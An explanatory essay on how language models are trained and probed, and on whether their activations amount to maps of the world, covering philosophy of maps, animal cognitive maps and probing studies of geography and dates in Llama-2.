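# Language models as maps of the world, and how their outputs are checked where there is no ground truth

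## How a language model learns from text

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a huge collection of text to predict what comes next. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers can recover facts about the world, such as a city's latitude, from the numbers a trained model computes while processing the city's name. Some of them describe what they recover as a map. Judging that description, or what models write on subjects where nobody keeps a list of right answers, requires some knowledge of what these numbers are, where they come from and how researchers read them.

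### One sentence on its way through a model

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traces the words "The man I saw yesterday" through Pythia-70m, a small open model from a family developed for research. The model first splits the text into tokens. A common word is one token, while a less common word is often split into several. Each of these five words is one token, as is "uphold", but "upholds" is split into "up" and "holds". Every token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of 50,304 entries. The numbers are arbitrary, so 564 for "go" and 4566 for "goes" don't show that the two are forms of one verb.

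For each token, the model looks up a vector, in this case a list of 512 numbers. Six layers then revise the five vectors, one layer after another. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position collect information from the positions before it. The model computes a relevance score for each pair of positions and passes more information from the earlier position to the later one when the score is high. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives the example of "river bank", where attention brings information from "river" to "bank" and so distinguishes the side of a river from the financial institution. The layer's other component processes each position separately. Each component adds its result to the position's existing vector, so the vector after layer three is the vector after layer two plus the two results from layer three.

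An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. Researchers inspect activations when they look for a map.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position, "yesterday", with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. If a verb comes next, "is" should get more probability than "are", because the subject is "man". The word "yesterday" alone doesn't indicate the subject, so that information has to come from the position of "man", and only attention moves information between positions. In sentences where other words separate subject and verb, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that the information moves both directly and through the token just after the subject. To write text, the model picks a token, appends it and runs the whole computation again.

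Current models follow the same scheme on a larger scale. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of fully open models from Abu Dhabi, the largest of which has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, 61 layers and vectors of 6,144 numbers.

### What each stage of training rewards

The model's adjustable numbers, or weights, start out random, so its first predictions are useless. Pre-training improves them by repeating the same process many times. The model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of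 web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, much of it synthetic rather than written by people.

This procedure rewards a model only for matching the text. The model gets as much reward for predicting a false sentence as a true one if the false one is what the document contains. Knowing facts still improves its predictions whenever the next word depends on one, as in "Oslo is the capital of". The training objective alone doesn't show that a trained model contains nothing except word prediction. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for drawing that conclusion, which confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. Finding out what the system does requires examining the trained model.

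After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it is given. Given a quiz question, it may well produce another, since quiz pages often list questions one after another. Post-training changes the weights further so that the model answers the question instead. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on the subject, Verma (2026) sorts post-training methods by what judges the model's outputs.

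One method supplies example answers and rewards the model for reproducing them. In another, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model's weights are adjusted to favor answers that score well. Türkoğlu describes an early demonstration in which OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human feedback, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. About 40 people, mostly English speakers, supplied the feedback. A third method uses a program to check the result, for instance by running a unit test or comparing a final number with the recorded solution. With rewards for correct answers in the right format, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition. Its developers noted that this method leaves open how to handle tasks that no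 program can reliably check.

Companies combine these methods. In the document that accompanied Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes post-training toward the values in a written constitution and says that it pays workers to select preferred answers, among other tasks. So a model may use the same weights to solve an algebra problem and to judge a sonnet, but have been trained on the first kind of task with rewards for correctness and on the second with rewards for somebody's approval.

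### Vectors that ignore the sentence

Researchers were turning words into vectors well before large language models existed. A static word embedding is one fixed list of numbers per word, computed from which words occur together. GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, is built by counting how often each word appears near every other word, then fitting vectors that reproduce the pattern of the counts, as described in the survey *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing* (2026). Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

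The sentence at hand plays no part. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, points out that "sharp" has the same static vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". To represent a longer phrase, Barenholtz averages the vectors of its words, which discards their order, so that "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" come out identical. Activations differ on both counts. The activation at "bank" after a few layers depends on whether "river" or "savings" came before it, and swapping dog and man changes the activations too. (In a model that works from left to right, the activation at "sharp" cannot yet reflect the "pain" that follows. The difference shows up one word later.)

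A language model also starts with fixed vectors, one per token, so the contrast is slightly less sharp than it sounds. The layers above add everything that depends on context. But many names have no single starting vector. Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the place names and names of historical figures that Barenholtz examined into more than one token, and the model has to combine these tokens through attention.

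Static embeddings are a useful control when researchers predict latitudes from a model's activations and treat this as evidence that the model has learned where places are. If latitudes can also be predicted from static embeddings, then information about which words occur together is enough to achieve the accuracy seen with those embeddings, without any processing of the sentence.

### Reading an activation with a probe

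The instrument for such readings is the probe, a simple function that researchers fit to predict some property from activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version as a way to see what each layer of a network makes available. For latitude it amounts to a weighted sum:

predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

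Here a₁ to a_d are the numbers in the activation, and the researcher fits w₁ to w_d and b. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this for 39,585 places around the world. They ran each place's name through Llama-2 models, saved the activation at the name's last token for every layer, and chose the probe's weights to minimize the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. They did not change the language models.

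An activation in these models holds between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, enough for a probe to memorise many places. Success on the places used for fitting therefore proves little, and the probe has to be tested on held-out places, whose coordinates were not used in fitting. The choice of held-out places also matters. Locating one Italian town is easier when the probe was fitted on a hundred others than when all of Italy was held out.

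For a quantity like latitude the usual score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe has an R-squared of 1, one that does no better than guessing the average has an R-squared of 0, and a worse one has a negative R-squared. For example, three held-out cities, Oslo, Cairo and Kampala, have latitudes of roughly 60, 30 and 0 degrees. Guessing the average, 30, gives squared errors of 900, 0 and 900, or 1,800 in all. A probe that misses each city by 6 degrees has squared errors of 36 each, or 108 in all. Its R-squared is 1 − 108/1,800, or 0.94, even though 6 degrees of latitude is more than 600 kilometres. When the targets spread over the whole globe, a probe can have a high R-squared and still place a city in the wrong country.

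For a property with two values, such as singular or plural, the probe outputs a probability, and researchers can count how often it is right.

### Changing the activation

A good score shows that a probe can find the information, but not that the model relies on it, as Gurnee and Tegmark say of their own probes. The researcher adds the probe, and it may pick up a pattern that plays no part in the model's predictions.

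For example, *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT, an older model that learns to fill in a blanked-out word instead of the next one. Linear probes on BERT's activations removed nearly all uncertainty about whether a noun or verb was singular or plural. The researchers then intervened, changing activations on purpose to see whether the output changed as expected. Erasing the number information that the noun probe had found at the subject's position made BERT worse at choosing the verb form, but erasing what the verb probe had found at the same position did no harm. Both probes had detected number, but BERT was using different parts of its activations for nouns and for verbs.

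But erasing information can only damage a model's performance, and many other changes would damage it too. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) tried to reverse the information instead. They gave BERT sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy" with the verb blanked out, and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". They fitted probes to 4,000 activations to find a handful of directions that separate singular from plural subjects. They then measured how far each activation lay along those directions and subtracted a multiple of that amount. Subtracting it once erases the information, and subtracting it twice moves the activation to its mirror image. The effects were strongest when they subtracted it five times.

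Before the change, BERT chose the correct verb in 91.7% of cases. After the change, applied at the eighth of its twelve layers to every position in the sentence, it chose the wrong verb in 84.6%. If the change had only scrambled the activations, the error rate should have moved toward 50%. The much higher rate is what one would expect if the later layers use these directions to determine whether the subject is singular or plural. The same change applied to words other than nouns and verbs left BERT's predictions for those words intact, whereas a change along random directions ruined them.

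Solinsky and Pakhomov extend the experiment to models that predict the next token, with less clear-cut results. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a short list of features, each with a strength. When they set a plural noun's most influential plural feature to its value for a singular noun, Pythia-70m's verb preference moved 64% of the way toward singular in sentences like "The men that the dog sees". The opposite swap, on a singular noun, moved it only 21% of the way toward plural. They infer that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, showed the same lopsided response. Llama-3.1-8b did not, although it also mostly marked plurals.

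One feature strongly promoted plural verbs when turned up by hand. When the model ran normally, though, the feature tracked whether the nearer noun ("dog" in the example) was singular or plural, and had no role in making the verb agree with the distant subject. Intervening on a feature shows what a model responds to, but finding out what the model normally does also requires checking that the feature takes the relevant values without intervention.

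### When there is a right answer to compare with

All these experiments depend on ground truth, a record of right answers obtained independently of the model, against which researchers score its outputs. Hao and Linzen could call a verb wrong because English grammar determines which form is correct, and Gurnee and Tegmark could score a latitude because someone had recorded where the places are.

City coordinates are very well suited to testing a language model, because surveyors and satellites establish them independently of any model, and two competent people who disagree can go and measure. The test itself, however, uses an answer key, a set of recorded answers that stands in for the truth. Gurnee and Tegmark took their key for world places from DBpedia, a public database built from Wikipedia. Such keys contain both errors and conventions. For example, this one gives a single point for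 the Caspian Sea, which is about a thousand kilometres long. But when a coordinate is wrong, there is a true location to compare it with and a known way to correct it.

There is no ground truth for whether a poem is good. Critics' ratings and reader surveys are real data, but they record what people think of the poem, and if critics and readers disagree, no further measurement can settle which group is right. The same problem affects probes, because they need labels. A probe for poem quality has to be fitted to some group's ratings, so a high R-squared would mean that the activations predict those ratings. Post-training can likewise reward a model for writing poems that raters like, but there is no further standard to train it on.

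The first question is whether a language model's internal states form a map, meaning that their arrangement matches the arrangement of things in the world and the model uses that match. The second is what anyone can compare a model's output with when it gives its view on a moral dilemma, a political dispute or a poem, and there is no answer key.

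## What makes something a map

A map carries information partly through how its parts are arranged. Once a cartographer has put dots for Paris, Dresden and Warsaw in the right places on a map of Europe, the map also shows that Dresden lies between the other two and is closer to Warsaw than to Paris, though nobody entered those facts separately. A thermometer carries information about a room, because the height of its liquid depends on the temperature, but it isn't a map because it has no such arrangement of parts.

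A single latitude that a probe recovers from an activation is like the thermometer reading. Anyone who calls the activations a map is also making a claim about how the activations for different places relate to one another.

### Korzybski's three cities

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer turned independent scholar, used an example of three cities in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in 1931 and again in his 1933 book *Science and Sanity*. A traveller going east reaches Paris, then Dresden, then Warsaw. Korzybski imagined a map that puts Paris between Dresden and Warsaw. All three cities are correctly labelled, but anyone who travels by the map will go astray because the order is wrong. Korzybski wrote that a map is not the territory but, "if correct, it has a similar structure to the territory", and that this makes it useful.

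Of Korzybski's principles, only the one that the map is not the territory became famous. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, an essay on the blog Mapping as Process, traces how the popular writer S. I. Hayakawa restated the principles in 1939 and left out the similarity in structure between map and territory. The essay also criticizes Korzybski for assuming that all maps are scaled-down copies of the earth's surface and exist to guide travel.

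Saying that a map and its territory have "similar structure" leaves open which relations they share. A subway diagram keeps the order of the stations but distorts the distances between them, so it is reliable for counting stops but not for deciding whether to walk. A claim that a language model's activations share structure with the world is just as incomplete until someone names the relations.

### How maps differ from sentences

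A long enough list of sentences could state everything that a map of the three cities shows. Philosophers disagree about whether a map is fundamentally such a list. Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi argued in 1999 that it is close to one. Camp (2018) sets out their account and rejects it in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*. For Casati and Varzi, a region of the map works like a name and a color like a predicate, so blue ink on a region amounts to the sentence "this part of the world is water". The blue layer is true if every blue region stands for water and every other region stands for somewhere dry. The whole map is true if all its layers are.

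The condition on regions that aren't blue gives blank areas a meaning. If a published map marks lighthouses but shows none on a headland, readers conclude that the headland has no lighthouse. Ordinary sentences don't work this way, since "Dresden has an airport" leaves open whether Paris has one. Michael Rescorla, another philosopher, took this difference as evidence that placing a marker on a map differs from applying a predicate to a name. Camp thinks the difference is less sharp. If a friend sketches the way to a party and marks one gas station just before a turn, nobody concludes that it's the only one on the route. How much readers can infer from a blank area depends on what the map is for, and listeners draw similar conclusions from what a speaker leaves out.

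Camp puts more weight on what happens when someone corrects a map. Moving Dresden's dot necessarily changes its distance and direction from every other dot on the sheet. Someone who corrects Dresden's position in a list of sentences must also find and correct every other sentence that depended on it, and may miss some. Camp concludes that a map represents spatial relations by having spatial relations of its own. This also limits what a map can express, because a mapmaker can't show that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun without giving that person a location.

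Camp allows that brains and computers may contain maps, even though they contain no sheet of paper. The parts of such a map would have to be related in some way, so that changing their relations automatically makes the matching change in what they represent, and they would need the function of representing a domain with that structure. *Cognitive maps and the language of thought* (Rescorla 2009) gives an example from robotics, where programs navigate by computing over maps whose structure is geometric and not at all like that of sentences.

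Activations fit this picture imperfectly. In Gurnee and Tegmark's study, the activations for different places came from separate runs of the model, and the researchers collected them afterwards. Similarly, the possible heights of the liquid in a thermometer have the same order as temperatures, but only one height occurs at a time. Blank areas have no clear counterpart either. A model computes an activation for any name, even an invented one, and a probe will turn it into coordinates. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether moving one of these "dots" has the effects it would have on a real map.

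### Cognitive maps in animals

Psychologists extended the word "map" to nervous systems. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (2022) recounts how Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948 to explain the behavior of rats in mazes. Well-fed rats that wandered through a maze without any reward still learned routes through it, and rats could learn to take shortcuts. Tolman argued that the dominant theory of the time, which treated behavior as learned responses to stimuli, could not explain these results, and that the rats must have something like a map of their surroundings.

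In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported finding place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is at a particular location. These cells are a possible neural basis for a map of the environment. Neighboring cells in the tissue do not generally represent neighboring places, but cells for nearby places tend to fire together. This joint firing mirrors the layout of the environment, so the relation in the brain that corresponds to distance need not itself be a distance.

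Others thought that the term had come to mean too many things. Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?*, found two main definitions in use. Some researchers meant a powerful memory of landmarks that allows an animal to take shortcuts it has never taken before. Others meant any representation of space, so every animal that represents space has a cognitive map by definition. Bennett argued that nobody had demonstrated the first kind, because apparently new shortcuts could be explained in other ways. The animal might have taken the route before. It might be keeping track of the distances and directions it has moved, which requires no memory of landmarks. Or it might recognize a familiar landmark from a new angle and head for it, which could explain how a honeybee trained to feed at two sites flies straight from one to the other. Bennett found no study of insects, birds, rodents or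 primates that had ruled out all three explanations, and recommended dropping the term.

Guest and Martin (2025), in *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, complain that some researchers now use "cognitive map" for mental representation in general. They add that a map explains nothing unless something reads it, and that a theory that relies on an unexplained inner reader only moves the problem to that reader. Clearer definitions may not be enough to settle such disputes. Dhein (2023) concluded that the long argument over whether insects have cognitive maps persists because the rival groups have different aims, favor different species and use different methods.

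Bennett's objection applies to language models with little change. If a model correctly answers that Dresden is closer to Warsaw than Paris is, it may have computed this from something like a map, or the sentence may have been in its training data.

It is also unclear how far the word "map" applies beyond physical space. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* notes that there is no standard account of maps and starts from four conditions proposed by Rescorla. Under these conditions, a map represents geometric aspects of physical space, can be accurate or inaccurate, has geometric structure itself, and is accurate only if it reproduces the relevant geometry of the region. The chapter adds that something with all these properties "is not really a map" if no one ever uses it to navigate or if it could never change with new information.

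To extend the idea to other subjects, we have to drop the requirement that a map represent physical space. In one experiment the chapter describes, people learned to match symbols with drawings of birds that varied in neck height and leg length, so that each bird had a position in a two-dimensional "bird space". Their brain scans showed a six-fold symmetry that researchers associate with grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. If the interpretation is right, the brain uses some of the same mechanisms for abstract space as for physical space. The idea of a map works best for subjects that have something like distance. Birds with slightly different necks are clearly close together, but it's much less obvious what would count as the distance between two political opinions.

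### Structural correspondence

Shared structure has a precise definition. The Brains Blog's *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* traces most modern versions to theorists including the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, who required every relation between things in the represented system to have a counterpart between the items that stand for them. In symbols, let R be a relation among things in the world and S a relation among internal states. A pairing f that assigns a state f(x) to each thing x is a structural correspondence if, for all x and y,

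R(x, y) holds if and only if S(f(x), f(y)) holds.

Betweenness works the same way, with three places to fill instead of two. For distances, the condition is that a single scale factor c converts one kind of distance into the other:

distance between x and y = c × distance between f(x) and f(y)

Real systems satisfy such conditions only approximately. Suppose a tiny model assigns the vectors (0, 0) to Paris, (3, 4) to Dresden and (4.8, 6.4) to Warsaw. The straight-line distance between Paris and Dresden is then √(3² + 4²) = 5. The last column of the table shows the distances after swapping the vectors for Paris and Dresden.

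| Pair | On the ground | Between vectors | Kilometres per unit | Between vectors after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris–Dresden | 850 km | 5 | 170 | 5 |
| Dresden–Warsaw | 520 km | 3 | 173 | 8 |
| Paris–Warsaw | 1,370 km | 8 | 171 | 3 |

With the original assignment of vectors to cities, one unit between vectors corresponds to about 170 kilometres for every pair of cities, so the vectors preserve distances. The exchange changes only which vector is assigned to which city, but it produces Korzybski's faulty map, with Paris in the middle.

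A correspondence can also hold for some relations and fail for others. If we move Warsaw's vector to (9, 12), Dresden still lies between Paris and Warsaw, but the distance from Dresden to Warsaw is now 10 units, twice the distance from Paris to Dresden. On the ground, Dresden is closer to Warsaw than to Paris.

Suppose the three cities have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every pair is equally far apart, so the arrangement contains no information about geography. A linear probe can still recover all three latitudes perfectly by using them as its weights: 48.9, 51.1 and 52.2. The probe is then a lookup table, with the vectors as labels. If we add a fourth position to the vectors and label Prague (0, 0, 0, 1), the probe has no fitted weight for that position, so its prediction for Prague would be arbitrary.

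### Why correspondence alone is cheap

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem that affects every definition of this kind. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it, because any collection with enough things in it can have any structure.

We can pair a shoe, a stamp and a fork with Paris, Dresden and Warsaw, and define a relation, "flanked", that holds among the objects exactly when betweenness holds among their paired cities. Dresden lies between Paris and Warsaw, so the stamp is flanked by the shoe and the fork. This satisfies the definition of structural correspondence, wherever the objects are. We can match distances too, by assigning the number 850 to the shoe and the stamp because Paris and Dresden are about 850 km apart. The correspondence exists,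 but it is no evidence that the objects have anything to do with Europe.

This correspondence fails because the relation among the objects was made up to match the answer. In the example with (0, 0), (3, 4) and (4.8, 6.4), the relation was ordinary distance, which anyone could have chosen before looking at an atlas. A correspondence is informative to the extent that it uses relations fixed in advance.

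Researchers who fit probes regain some of Newman's freedom, because they choose which directions to look in. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that vectors with a very large number of entries almost certainly have some linear projection onto any model of moderate size, for trivial reasons. With the three label vectors, for example, different weights would place Paris, Dresden and Warsaw in Australia just as easily. An activation with thousands of numbers offers the same freedom for thousands of cities. Testing the probe on places not used to fit it removes most of that freedom.

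Another response is to require that the system use the correspondence. Artiga (2026) roughly defines a structural representation as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence to accomplish a task. The shoe, the stamp and the fork fail this test because nothing uses their flanking relation. Whether a system passes depends largely on what counts as use. Some philosophers require exploitation, meaning that the correspondence must help explain why the system succeeds. Artiga doubts that the concept of structural representation, on any interpretation, can explain what philosophers have used it to explain.

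### A definition built for experiments

Li and colleagues wanted a definition of "world model" that researchers could test on an actual network. Their main example is a neuron that Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017, in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activity indicated very accurately whether a review was positive or negative.

The definition starts with a world, W, which here includes the reviewers and their feelings. An observation function, α, turns the world into data. Here, α is the process of people writing reviews and someone collecting them, and it doesn't need an explicit formula. The network's early computations, f₁, turn the resulting text into activations, and its later ones, f₂, turn the activations into a prediction of the next character.

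The world model itself, M, is a simplified picture of the world, in this case just the reviewer's sentiment. There are two ways to get to it. One starts from the world directly, through a modeling function φ. Human readers who label each review as positive or negative stand in for that function. The other goes through the network, using a readout function g that takes activations as its input. Here g reads off the value of one neuron. The network contains a world model if both routes give the same result, at least approximately, for any state w of the world:

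φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Both φ and g have to be simple, or the definition would be trivial. If g were arbitrarily complicated, the readout could do all the computation itself. A linear probe is a typical choice for g. For φ, Li and colleagues require only that a person can understand the function, and they acknowledge that this criterion is vague.

The definition still lets in uninteresting cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. They call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function could have read it directly from the input. This condition is harder to meet than it may seem, because word co-occurrence counts, the basis of static embeddings, already contain a rough linear model of facts ranging from gender to geography. Li and colleagues therefore say that more work would be needed to show that the geography Gurnee and Tegmark found is learned in this sense.

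Whether something qualifies as a map can depend on what counts as a "comparably simple" readout of the input. The readout for the sentiment neuron is a single number, and the closest equivalent for the input would look at a single character, which reveals next to nothing about sentiment. But if a weighted count of words like "great" and "refund" were allowed, it would recover a good deal of the sentiment without any network. When the input and the activations differ greatly in size, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the early computations with a random function and checking whether a simple readout works equally well.

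A world model is "emergent" if no simple function could read it from the output either. A network trained to classify reviews as positive or negative has to produce the sentiment as its answer, so finding sentiment one step earlier is no surprise. Radford's network only had to produce the next character. (Elsewhere "emergent" often describes abilities that appear suddenly in training, which is not what Li and colleagues mean.)

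None of this guarantees that the network uses its world model. Its later layers might read only one half of the activations while the world model is in the other half. To count as "causal", a world model must make a predictable difference to some aspect of the output. Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the neuron's value while the network wrote. The network produced negative reviews when the value was zero and positive ones when it was one. The neuron does not determine the next character by itself, so it explains only part of what the network does. A later paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, though Li and colleagues consider those results unclear.

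They do not require a network to simulate what would happen if someone acted, although stricter uses of "world model" do. They also expect general-purpose systems to have at best local world models, which work only for some kinds of input.

Under this definition, an experiment can refute the claim that a network models the world. The definition also separates questions that people often confuse. However, it does not distinguish a map from something like a thermometer, which tracks one quantity on one scale, so the sentiment neuron meets it. Nor does it distinguish a mistaken model from a poor fit, because disagreement between the two routes shows only that the equation holds less well.

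### Three senses of "informational map"

"Informational map" is not an established technical term, and people who apply it to language models can mean it in a weak, a middle or a strong sense.

A model has an informational map of a domain, in the weak sense, if we can decode information about the domain from its internal states. The three label vectors meet this standard, and so does a thermometer. The standard is easy to meet, but finding that a system that has learned only from text meets it is still a discovery.

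In the middle sense, the arrangement of the states also preserves relations in the domain, such as order or distance. To avoid Newman's objection, researchers have to say which relations they mean and how they measure them before they look at the places held out for testing. The vectors (0, 0), (3, 4) and (4.8, 6.4) preserve such relations, but the labels do not. A linear probe for latitude and longitude that does well on held-out places is evidence for a map in this sense, because directions fitted on other places also give roughly the right positions for these.

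In the strong sense, the model also uses the arrangement, and it can be wrong about the domain. Suppose a model uses its vectors for Paris and Dresden to answer which city is nearer to Warsaw. Swapping the two vectors should change its answer from Dresden to Paris, and the new answer should be a mistake about Europe. An intervention can test whether the answer changes. It is harder to establish that the new answer is a mistake about Europe, because a map's structure doesn't determine what it is a map of. Camp describes a floor plan that the head of a drugstore chain draws up for all its branches, which fits every store built to follow it. Korzybski's faulty map likewise fits any three cities that lie in the order it shows, so it is wrong about Paris only if something other than its fit makes it a map of Paris.

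## Geography and time recovered from a model's internal states

Places and dates make a good first test for an informational map because the relations to look for are already known. The distance from Dresden to Warsaw and the fact that Cleopatra died before Dante don't depend on what researchers find in a model's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama-2, a family of open language models from Meta.

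### A world map from Llama-2

Besides the 39,585 places around the world, Gurnee and Tegmark compiled lists of places in the United States and in New York City, historical figures, songs, films and books, and New York Times headlines. For each list, they fitted linear probes to the activations and scored the probes on held-out items. The table gives R-squared for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models.

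| What the probe predicts | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates, United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Coordinates, New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Publication date, headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. The scores were almost the same whether a prompt asked for the latitude and longitude or contained only the place's name, so Llama-2 computes something about location even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

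Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or more coherent representations that reflect the real world, and they concluded that models learn the latter. They wrote of "literal world models" in the first version of the paper, but claimed only "basic ingredients of a world model" in the later one.

They also saw that a high score could be misleading. If Llama-2's activations record only which country a place is in, a probe can still score well by learning one latitude per country and putting every French town at 47 degrees north. All the geometry would then come from the coordinates the researchers supplied, as with the label vectors for Paris, Dresden and Warsaw.

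To test this, they fitted the probe without any places from one country, then used it to locate those places. They scored each place by the share of all places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. With the largest model, that share averaged 7% when the fitting data included other places in the same country and 16% when it didn't. Random guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put the left-out countries in the right direction but the wrong spot. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century made almost no difference.

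Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence because the groups a place belongs to can be nested, as France is within western Europe. A probe trained without any French towns would still place one near Belgium if the activation marked it as western European.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, accepted the results but rejected the conclusion. The published map places a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Marcus called correlations between cities and what people write about them "no substitute for a map", and pointed out that researchers had extracted rough geography from text in 2009 and 2017 with much simpler methods. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus consulted, added that longitude on this map runs from −180 to 180 without the two ends meeting. Davis was also willing to bet that Llama-2 doesn't use these positions when asked how far apart two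 cities are, but only experiments on the model's use of them can settle that.

The cities in the Atlantic are weaker evidence than they seem. If an activation fits a town in Ohio about as well as one in England, a probe that minimizes squared error will put the town halfway between the two, in the ocean. The probe also causes part of the longitude problem, since Gurnee and Tegmark fitted it to numbers from −180 to 180. The point about simpler methods is more serious because it leaves open how much of the map word counts alone would produce.

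Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) had already faced the same question in a study of color. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* compared the vectors of color words in BERT-type models with a color space in which distance reflects how different two colors look to people. The two arrangements matched to a significant degree, although the models had learned only from text. Co-occurrence counts and static embeddings also matched the color space, but less well.

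### How much static embeddings recover

Barenholtz ran the missing comparison by probing static word embeddings, averaged over each name, instead of activations. He used the same places, 37,539 historical figures, held-out items and kind of probe. Three widely used sets of embeddings gave an R-squared of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Word associations therefore yield at least half of Llama-2's score, though a clear gap remains.

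To find out what information a probe could use in these vectors, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of place names farther east, west, north or south. The names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", those of western places to the names of American universities, and those of southern places to words like "dengue" and "mozambican". Similarity to a single word can correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

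Averaged word vectors have a problem with shared names. The vector for "Paris" mixes the French capital with the town in Texas and everyone named Paris. Barenholtz avoided this with Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, fitted to the words around links to that article and to the articles it is linked with. The next table compares representations on the held-out items that have such a vector. Half of the predictions have an error smaller than the median error.

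| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

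By R-squared, the article vectors match Pythia on places and come close to Llama-2 on years of death. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison favors the article vectors. Each vector already belongs to the right Paris, whereas a language model has to infer which Paris is meant from the name, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the list of places. The match with Pythia also depends on the measure. Pythia's typical error is only half as large as that of the article vectors, but a few errors of half the globe can lower R-squared enough to offset many accurate predictions.

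An untrained network is another useful control because it shows how well a probe can score before any learning has taken place. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out Manhattan intersections from a trained network's activations with an R-squared of 0.988. With a network of the same design but random weights, the R-squared was still 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude.

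### Countries, continents and centuries

Barenholtz also examined what gives the language models their advantage. Predicting each place's location as the average position of its country would give an R-squared of 0.96, higher than any Llama-2 model's score. A model can therefore score 0.9 without representing where places are within their countries. For historical figures, the century of death alone gives an R-squared of almost exactly 1, because the deaths span nearly 2,800 years.

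To test for detail finer than country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates and correlated what remained. A correlation of 1 would mean that the probe arranges places within their countries perfectly, and 0 that it captures none of their arrangement. Llama-2-7B reached 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, Pythia 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe about 0.05. No representation exceeded 0.14 for the order of historical figures within centuries. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R-squared for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. So most of the map's apparent accuracy comes from sorting places by country. Places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and word associations capture that kind of similarity.

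In a further analysis, Barenholtz found stronger evidence for a map after removing from the activations everything that country membership could predict. A new probe fitted to the remainder could not identify which part of the globe a place was in, but its correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had apparently missed these finer differences because getting the country right reduces squared error much more. When he also removed what GloVe could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of the finer arrangement can't be recovered linearly from averaged word vectors.

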